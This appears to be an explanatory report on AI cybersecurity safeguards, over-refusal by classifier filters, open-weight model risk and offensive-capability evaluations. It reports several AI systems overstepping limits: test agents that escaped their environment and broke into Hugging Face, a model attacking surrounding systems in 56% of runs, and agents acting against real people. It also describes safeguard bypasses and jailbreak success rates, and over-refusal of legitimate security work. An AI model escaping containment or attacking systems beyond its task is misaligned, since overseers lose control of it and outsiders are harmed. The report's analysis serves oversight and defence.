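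Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cybersecurity requests, while the stronger Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all blocks fell into these two categories, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

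A filter may block fewer requests because it makes fewer mistakes or because it lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean that most of the reduction came from blocking fewer legitimate requests, but the fall in blocks alone can't confirm this.

### Exemptions for verified defenders

A filter screens the text of a request but usually cannot verify who sent it. Companies can partly solve this by checking customers in advance. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets security professionals apply to have some blocks removed.

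On Opus 5, the programme allows vulnerability research and bug bounty hunting, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their products. Business customers can also apply for permission to do penetration testing. A hospital would need this permission to test its own defences with Opus 5.

Anthropic has gradually added stronger models to its verification programme. It first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for defensive security work. In September, it advised security professionals to use Opus 5 with an exemption if Fable 5.1 blocked their work, and promised to add Mythos 5.1 to the verification programme soon. With the November release, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity to apply for Mythos through the programme, which the company had recently expanded.

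Any business with a Claude Enterprise plan can also use Anthropic's stronger model, Mythos 5.2, without joining the verification programme, but only through a product called Claude Security. The product scans the customer's code for flaws, suggests repairs for people to review, and tracks whether anyone has fixed the problems.

Because of these exemptions, Anthropic's products have no single refusal rate for cybersecurity. A penetration tester with an exemption and a student with an ordinary account can send the same request to the same model and get different results. A test that uses only ordinary accounts measures the refusal rate for users like the student.

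### Complaints about over-refusal

Security professionals objected to the filters on Fable 5 soon after its release in June. SC Media reported complaints from Valentina Palmiotti of IBM and from Matt Suiche, a security researcher, that the filters were blocking harmless security work.

*Claude Fable 5*, a post on the security firm CovertSwarm's blog, reports that users who asked Fable 5 to reason through the steps of an attack, or to analyse malicious code for defensive purposes, frequently got Opus 4.8 instead. Defenders need analysis of malicious code after an attack to learn what an unfamiliar program did on their systems. CovertSwarm nonetheless found Anthropic's reasons for the design convincing.

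In the company's coding test, Opus 5 helped with 99.82% of permitted requests, but that test left out the filters people were complaining about. In *CyberDualEval*, where the filters were on, five commercial services each refused at least 28% of the safe requests. The requests were also different, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who read only the company's test would greatly underestimate how often a security professional is blocked.

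Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some legitimate work. It sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, and calls this a safety margin. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the false alarms to frustrate users, but considered them acceptable in order to make the model's other abilities widely available. It also said that it would keep refining the classifiers to reduce false alarms.

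The blogger thezvi defends this trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic would not have released the model to everyone without filters, so the realistic alternative to users getting Opus in 5% of cases was getting it in all of them. He still wants Anthropic to reduce the figure to 1% and eventually 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

This argument works well for people who rarely ask about security, but less well for security professionals, whose requests might trigger the filters all day. For them, Fable 5 was in practice little more than Opus 4.8 with an extra step, and the verification programme matters much more than the average block rate.

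Outside pressure can make a filter stricter. In June, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests from programmers doing routine coding and debugging unrelated to security.

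The effect on ordinary work persisted into the next version. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. The two products use the same model. The post cites a footnote in Anthropic's table of results and attributes the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks were not security work.

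Anthropic has tried to measure how often its filters mistakenly block defensive security work. The company took a sample of security-related sessions with older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many of those each set of filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Using real sessions makes the test more realistic than one with invented prompts. However, the language model that picked out the defensive sessions may have trouble with the same ambiguous cases as the filters.

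### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter will produce mostly false alarms if malicious sessions are rare enough. If, hypothetically, 1 session in 10,000 were malicious, a filter that caught 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 105 false alarms for every correct flag.

Out of a million sessions, 100 are malicious, and the filter catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 9,999 of those. The share of its alarms that are correct is

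$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

More than 99 in every 100 alarms therefore concern someone who was doing nothing wrong. The general formula is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rc}{rc + (1-r)f}$$

where r is the share of sessions that are malicious, c is the share of malicious sessions that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on r, which statisticians call the base rate. If 1 session in 100 were malicious, the same filter would be right in about 49% of its alarms. Nobody knows the true base rate exactly, since a company cannot count the malicious sessions that it fails to notice.

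A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a classifier re-examines every session the first filter flagged, with the same accuracy and with errors unrelated to the first filter's. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 malicious sessions and only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Nearly half of the final alarms would then be correct, but the system as a whole would catch 90% of malicious sessions instead of 95%.

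Real filters would gain less than this because they tend to make mistakes on the same requests. If a probe flags a request, such as a question about how a piece of ransomware works, a classifier is likely to flag it too.

A safety margin has the opposite effect. Suppose the company makes the original filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of malicious sessions but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million sessions, it would catch four more malicious ones and flag 39,996 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Many people would accept the extra false alarms if one of the four sessions would otherwise have led to an attack that shut down a hospital, but the stricter filter would achieve very little if the four users could easily have got the same help elsewhere.

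How wide a safety margin is justified also depends on what happens after an alarm. In the first example, closing an account after one alarm would punish about a hundred innocent customers for every malicious one. Sending the request to a weaker model does much less damage when the filter is wrong, so a wide margin is easier to justify.

A company's published rate of false positives can be lower than the rate that legitimate users experience. Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier blocks something it is not intended to block, and it is intended to block penetration testing for ordinary users. If it blocks a tester who has a hospital's written permission, the tester would consider that a false positive, but Anthropic would not count it as one.

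### OpenAI and DeepSeek

Anthropic's coding test compares Claude models only with each other, so it cannot show whether they refuse more or less than OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4. *CyberDualEval* allows a comparison with models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company.

OpenAI's service, running GPT-6 Astra, explained flaws in nearly every case but refused every request to demonstrate or exploit one, regardless of how dangerous the demonstration would have been.

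This strictness is compatible with the training OpenAI described for GPT-5, which rewards the most helpful answer that is still safe. A filter can block a request regardless of what the model was trained to write.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused almost none of the same requests. Anyone can also run it on their own machines, with no filter, verification programme or fallback unless they add one.

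## Models that do not refuse

Three kinds of model comply with malicious requests: open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, helpful-only versions that AI companies keep for testing, and paid chatbots that sellers have advertised to criminals. Helpful-only versions have less refusal training than the public versions, or none. Access varies widely among the three, and in some cases a company can still cut off a user after the model has complied.

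### Helpful-only versions

Refusals make it hard for a company to measure how much damage its model could help someone do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish a cyber test of Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Without a version that complies, testers can't tell whether the model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it.

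Only the company's staff and any outside testers they select can use a helpful-only version. It has the same pre-training as the public model, so it should have much the same knowledge and skill. The company runs it on computers it controls, so it can record every session, restrict what the model can reach, and end a tester's access.

Controls on testing can fail. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing them.

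Outside testers may not get a helpful-only version of a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests leading American and Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the abilities of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with those of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI tested the American models without their filters but with their refusal training still in place. If the models refused any tasks, their scores understate what helpful-only versions could do.

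Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points on a test of exploit writing. GLM-5.2, which was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June, earned 21%. At that point, the models best at writing exploits were still on computers that their developers controlled.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running the largest ones takes far more than a laptop. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. Someone without such chips can rent them or use a hosting company that runs the model for its customers. A hosting company can watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this when users run the model themselves.

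AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains which safeguards depend on the developer's control of access. The table compares a developer's own service with a copy on a user's machine.

| Safeguard | Developer's service | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Active | Present in the original download, but users can often reverse it |
| Classifiers | Developer can block requests | None, unless the user adds them |
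| Account checks and bans | Developer can exclude a user | No account to check or close |
| Monitoring | Developer can look for misuse | Developer sees nothing |
| Repairs and withdrawal | Developer can change or withdraw the model | Existing copies keep working |

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could suspend it for everyone. It could not have done this if users already had their own copies.

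Refusal training is therefore the only safeguard in the table that comes with the download, and several governments have tested how well it works. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports an early test of three DeepSeek models and four American models. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

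TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different figures for requests about phishing, malware and other restricted uses: 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The article adds that CAISI tested the models on locally run weights. This can't be true of closed models such as GPT-5, so the comparison is partly between downloaded models and commercial services.

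A model that complies with a request may still not give a useful answer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading common defences, and measured both how often the model complied and how much relevant detail each answer contained. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even when testers tried publicly known ways to get round its refusals. The most effective of these methods tended to make its answers less detailed.

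GLM-5.2 never refused in a second test of ten tasks, each of which required an agent to develop an exploit for a known flaw in a component of the Chrome browser. Each task allowed up to 300 messages, so the model had many opportunities to stop. CAISI attributes the lack of refusals to the tasks having no openly malicious framing. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests that sounded malicious, but a request to develop an exploit did not trigger a refusal by itself.

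Ten tasks are too few to show that the model would never refuse such work. If r is the true refusal rate and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − r)<sup>10</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest refusal rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-r)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.26$$

A model that refused a quarter of such tasks could therefore have refused none in this test. The tasks were also similar to each other, which makes the sample even less informative. But other evidence supports the finding. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks. Its successor, GLM-5.3, refused nothing in *CyberDualEval*.

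CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises the result for its overall abilities. In AISI's own tests, the model occasionally refused narrow cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program functions), but these refusals did little to impede the testing.

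### Testing before release

A developer can repair a closed model after launch, but the most important tests of an open-weight model have to come before release. Testers also need to assume that some users will remove the model's refusals. CAISI notes that its own results give only a lower bound on misuse, because they measure only what users can get from a model by prompting it.

A worst-case test also has to allow for repeated attempts. Evaluators often count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, since attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

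$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On a real network, though, an early failure might alert defenders and prevent later attempts.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, made its Kimi K3 model available in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. The British and American institutes tested it in the meantime, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The model completed a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network in only one of ten attempts, which would still count as a success in a test that allowed that many.

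Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

Z.ai can screen and monitor use of the model on its own service, but a user who downloads the weights can run the model without either safeguard. The two weeks could make a lasting difference to a downloaded copy only if they were used to improve the model's own training, which users can often reverse.

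Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got round them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the finding is consistent with the government tests of GLM-5.2, which were run by an institution with no product to sell.

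### Paid services advertised to criminals

The criminal chatbots of 2023 attracted a lot of attention, but many of them were poor products or frauds. For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to October 2023. They searched for terms related to language models, filtered the results with GPT-4, and checked the remainder by hand, which left 25 listings for 14 services.

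In principle, anyone who paid could use the chatbots. Eight of the 14 charged by the month, from about $65 to $199, and others charged a single fee or sold messages in bundles. Lin and colleagues compare these prices favourably with the $399 that a traditional malware seller charged, but that seller offered malicious code, while the chatbots offered help in writing it.

Lin and colleagues obtained working samples of nine services, two for free and seven by purchase. Three others took the researchers' payment but never provided access, although their websites promised to send it automatically. One of the three had taken in more than $28,000 in two months. Its revenue shows that criminals wanted such a product, but not whether the product worked.

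The services that worked relied on models that other companies had built. Four of the nine ran on OpenAI models that ordinary developers could already use, so their customers paid mainly for a ready-made way to bypass the models' refusals. At least one other service appeared to use an open-weight model that did not refuse.

Some services wrote malicious code that compiled and evaded antivirus scanning. Others were better at phishing emails, and most did badly at building fake websites. Some of the advertisements were therefore true, but buyers had little way of knowing which. These results date from 2023, when the underlying models were far weaker than they are now.

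If a service depended on OpenAI's models, OpenAI could cut off every customer at once by closing the seller's account, but no AI company could do this if the seller ran a downloaded model. In both cases, customers had to trust a criminal with their requests.

Later research suggests that these services never became very important. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. They found that criminals who adopted AI mostly chose mainstream products over specialised criminal ones. Skilled users asked chatbots to check errors or supply routine code, much as other programmers do. Less skilled users gained little, because ready-made attack scripts were already available and easier to use.

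Hughes and colleagues also found signs that the safeguards on mainstream products were limiting harm. This makes sense if criminals prefer those products, since refusals then affect many of the people they are meant to stop. The benefit could shrink as open-weight models without effective refusals approach the mainstream ones in quality.

The study covers underground forums but not organised crime groups or states, which have more skill and less need to ask strangers for advice. It appeared in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't show how criminals responded to the much stronger models that followed.

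*All the Pieces Matter!* (November 2026) found a similar pattern in an underground fraud community. Members mostly discussed AI in the early stages, where people acquire skills and work out methods. Only 8 of more than 1,000 AI events were in the stages where they carry out a fraud and extract the money. The study concludes that its findings only partly support the common claim that AI makes cybercrime accessible to more people. Fraud requires different skills from writing malicious code, though, so this is indirect evidence about ransomware or wipers.

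### The dispute over open weights

The strongest objection to releasing the weights of a highly capable model is that nobody can undo the release. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that the developer loses control of the model upon release, and AISI calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A company can ban a gang that it catches using its closed model to attack hospitals, but if the model is open-weight, the gang keeps its copy and can go on using it even after the company releases a safer version.

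AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. That gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so defenders now have less time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

After GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI, like Anthropic, earns money from closed models. AISI's warning deserves more weight because the institute has no such financial interest and uses open-weight models in its own safety research.

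There is also good evidence in favor of releasing open-weight models. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the company's defenders turned to them because leading commercial models refused to help.

Privacy is another reason to use open-weight models. AISI notes that organisations can host them privately, without sending data back to the developer, and adapt them to particular tasks. Private hosting matters to a hospital because the files it examines after an attack may contain patient records. A private model could also help hospital staff check the compiled software in a medical device, a task that Anthropic's filters block for ordinary users. The developer also can't withdraw the model while the hospital is relying on it.

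eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running a model privately must manage access, logging, monitoring and security testing themselves. A large hospital group might have the staff for this, but a small hospital might need an outside firm and would then lose some of the privacy.

AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Lower prices help security teams with small budgets but also let attackers try more often.

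The claim that open-weight models add little risk is harder to assess. The best support for it comes from Hughes and colleagues, who studied novices who already had ready-made scripts and gained little from AI. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the flaws that models like Mythos were finding. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the British and American test of Kimi K3, in which the model achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on none of 41 exploit tasks. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

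Some of this evidence was soon out of date. GLM-5.3 came out weeks after the Kimi K3 test, and Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits on its own. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result that the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The evidence for low added risk is therefore strongest for unskilled forum users and the models of 2025. The added risk is probably larger for a skilled group with a model like GLM-5.3, because the group can correct the model's mistakes and use its output.

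Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders some of the benefit of a closed release. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai's delay was much shorter. Still, an AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that it was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for holding back weights. Two weeks may be enough to repair a website, but a hospital that has to wait for a manufacturer to update its scanners would probably need much longer.

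## Tests of what models can do with their safeguards off

Refusing a request prevents harm only if the model could have done what the user wanted. To find out whether it could, developers turn off the model's filters and score it on attack tasks run on computers they control.

Developers switch off different safeguards for these tests. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with the live service's protections disabled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives results for GPT-6 Astra that show what approved security professionals can get from the model through the company's Daybreak programme. Both models may still decline some tasks because of their training, so the scores may understate their skill.

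### Turning a flaw into a working exploit

Anthropic developed one test with Mozilla, using flaws in the Firefox 147 browser that Mozilla fixed in the next version. The model receives 50 kinds of crash that an older Claude model had found, works out which ones an attacker could use, and tries to build an exploit that reads and copies a secret. It makes five attempts from each kind of crash, or 250 in all. A full exploit scores 1, partial control scores 0.5, and no progress scores 0.

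| Model | Full exploits | Partial or full success | Share of these that were full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22 (8.8%) | 172 (68.8%) | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 131 (52.4%) | 218 (87.2%) | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 (88.4%) | 225 (90.0%) | 98% |

All three models usually made some progress, but they differed mainly in how often they finished. Mythos 5 turned nearly every promising start into a full exploit, while Opus 4.8 did so about one time in eight.

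The test leaves out a layer of protection that normally separates the browser from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not by themselves take over a user's machine. The model can also choose which crash to turn into an exploit, so the 131 successes may involve far fewer than 50 flaws.

ExploitBench, a public test, uses 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and counts how many of 16 stages a model completes on the way to a full exploit. Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts in all, five per flaw in each of two conditions. In one condition, the testing software prompted a model to keep trying if it gave up early. Mythos 5 produced 132 full exploits, Opus 5 produced 99, Opus 4.8 produced two and Sonnet 5 produced none.

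The average number of stages completed understates the gap between the two models for someone who needs a finished exploit. With encouragement, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 stages and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56, but Opus 4.8 produced almost no finished exploits.

Both tests start from known flaws. In a third, which Anthropic calls OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in fully updated open-source software and then exploit it. Opus 5 found at least a crash in 79.4% of about 830 cases, compared with 80% for Mythos 5 and 38.5% for Opus 4.8. Full control was rare. Mythos 5 achieved it on 13 targets, Opus 5 on four and Opus 4.8 on none. Anthropic used only cases where it knew a crash was possible, so the success rate on randomly chosen software would probably be lower.

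ExploitGym is much larger, with 869 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome and the core of the Linux operating system. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it with partners that included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The model receives a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to use them to run unauthorised code and read a secret. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 did substantially better than Opus 4.8 and approached Mythos 5 when each had two hours. The scoring has a weakness, because the model under test judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, but it could not fake the break-in because it had to produce the secret.

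OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model may have seen the answers in training. The company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on this version and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Memorised answers could explain part of the drop from 100%, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, and the two ExploitBench scores may not measure quite the same thing. The model did more than recall answers, since it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the new test.

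Switching safeguards off makes the tests themselves risky. OpenAI's agents were being tested on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI later simulated that situation and found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The AI Security Institute was testing seven models over 122 runs when some agents used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its work after tightening limits on internet access and adding live monitoring.

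### Attacks with many stages

An exploit is only one part of an attack. CyScenarioBench, from the security firm Irregular, tests whether a model can plan a whole operation, carry it out and recover from mistakes. Irregular based the scenarios on real incidents. The simulated networks include employees, some more careful than others, and monitoring that responds to intruders. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

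Anthropic used nine of the scenarios. The average solve rate was 47.0% for Mythos 5, 33.7% for Opus 5, 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 3.3% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 produced six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, but its solve rate here was only about 1.4 times as high. Long operations can fail for reasons that have little to do with writing exploits, such as the model losing track of the plan or persisting with an approach that cannot work.

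Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for that model, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once. Anthropic used a different selection of scenarios, so these figures do not show whether GPT-6 Astra is better than Mythos 5.

Irregular also gave the models shorter tasks. GPT-6 Astra was better at attacking than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. On tasks that required avoiding detection, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for Sol.

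A third set, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware in which Irregular plants no flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and built an exploit that would let an attacker with network access reach the data on the server.

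Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong protections. However, OpenAI reports that the model broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer in tests led by experts. Both findings can be true if OpenAI's targets were less well protected than Irregular's hardest ones, or if the model needed the experts' guidance to succeed.

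### The British institute's cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can get through a whole simulated network without human help. Each range has a goal, such as copying out data or disrupting equipment, and the model must link weaknesses on several machines to reach it. The institute builds in problems that are common in real networks, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords.

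AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three ranges, and Anthropic published the findings in July.

| Range | Simulated target | Results by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network with weak security, 32 steps | Opus 5 finished in 8 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life | Similar network with basic defences, 23 steps | No model finished; Opus 5 reached step 22, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview step 21 |
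| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Only Mythos Preview finished, in 3 of 10 attempts; Opus 5 reached 3 of 5 goals at best |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a test with about 20 computers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

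Small gains in reliability can produce large gains on a task this long. Suppose that a model completes each of the 32 steps with probability s and that one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is

$$P = s^{32}$$

A model that finishes 30% of the time would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps, and one that finishes 80% of the time at about 99.3%. The required rates are lower in real attempts because a model can retry a failed step, but the large effect of small gains in per-step success still helps explain why completion rates have risen so quickly.

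Ten attempts are too few to rank the best models. Eight successes are consistent with a true completion rate of about 44% to 97%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%. AISI therefore describes Opus 5 and the two Mythos models as similarly capable on this range.

Doing Life adds antivirus software to every computer, disables outdated ways of communicating, and protects network traffic from tampering. In its best attempt, Opus 5 got one step further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than either Mythos model.

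Opus 5 averaged more steps on the Cooling Tower range than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview. AISI draws no strong conclusion from this result about attacks on industrial equipment. In April, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so a model can fail there for reasons unrelated to its ability to attack machinery.

AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. AISI notes that its test ranges are small and lack much of the defensive software real companies use. The ranges record alarms, but no defenders respond. AISI also supplies a starting point and an objective, so the model does not have to choose a victim or find its own way in. However, AISI capped the amount of text a model could process in each attempt, and it expects a higher cap would improve the results.

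### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built a harder range, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards off, both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

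Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The range had automated security controls but no security team, so it did not test whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once somebody responded. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

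Even with that help, the result is a large advance on The Last Ones. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, with a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. The models also ran their own experiments, forming hypotheses and building tools to test them, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

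OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating.

Another of AISI's measures also points to rapid progress. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of cyber tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it would grow by a factor of

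$$2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$$

in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks it had.

Independent researchers have begun building tests that anyone can repeat. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open set of cyber ranges on which leading models completed a fair share of realistic tasks, including moving through simulated company networks and getting past defences on individual machines.

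Similar abilities are reaching models that users can download. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from Moonshot AI matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Neither model finished the institute's hardest range. Moonshot AI released the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

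### What the ranges imply for a hospital network

None of these ranges simulates a hospital. The Last Ones is probably closest to a small hospital or clinic with outdated software, reused passwords and nobody monitoring alarms. If an intruder was already inside such a network, a model like Opus 5 could probably do most of the remaining work. The cost would not deter many criminals, since a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost less than $200 even on Zero Energy, which is much harder.

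A large hospital is harder to compare with the ranges. It has far more computers than any of them, which gives an attacker more possible ways in but also more to search. It may also have staff who respond to alarms, and a 15-hour run would give them time to notice an intruder. Irregular's evasion results suggest that newer models are not much better at hiding. No published range result shows how often a model would succeed against a team trying to stop it.

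The results are also at best a loose guide to medical equipment such as scanners and infusion pumps, because Cooling Tower involves industrial machinery. A model that reached a hospital's patient records could still do great harm without interfering with any equipment.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in leading models changes the risk for all organisations. But attackers seem to be relying on familiar weaknesses for now. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that none of the weaknesses in a recent wave of AI-assisted attacks were new. A hospital that installs updates and removes reused passwords would therefore block many of the routes models take on the easier ranges, although Zero Energy shows that the strongest models can sometimes find others.

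### The New York University prototype

In 2025, researchers at New York University built a ransomware prototype to test whether a language model could carry out such an attack by itself. Unlike ordinary ransomware, whose code is written in advance, the prototype used an open-weight model to write code during the attack, tailored to the machine it was on.

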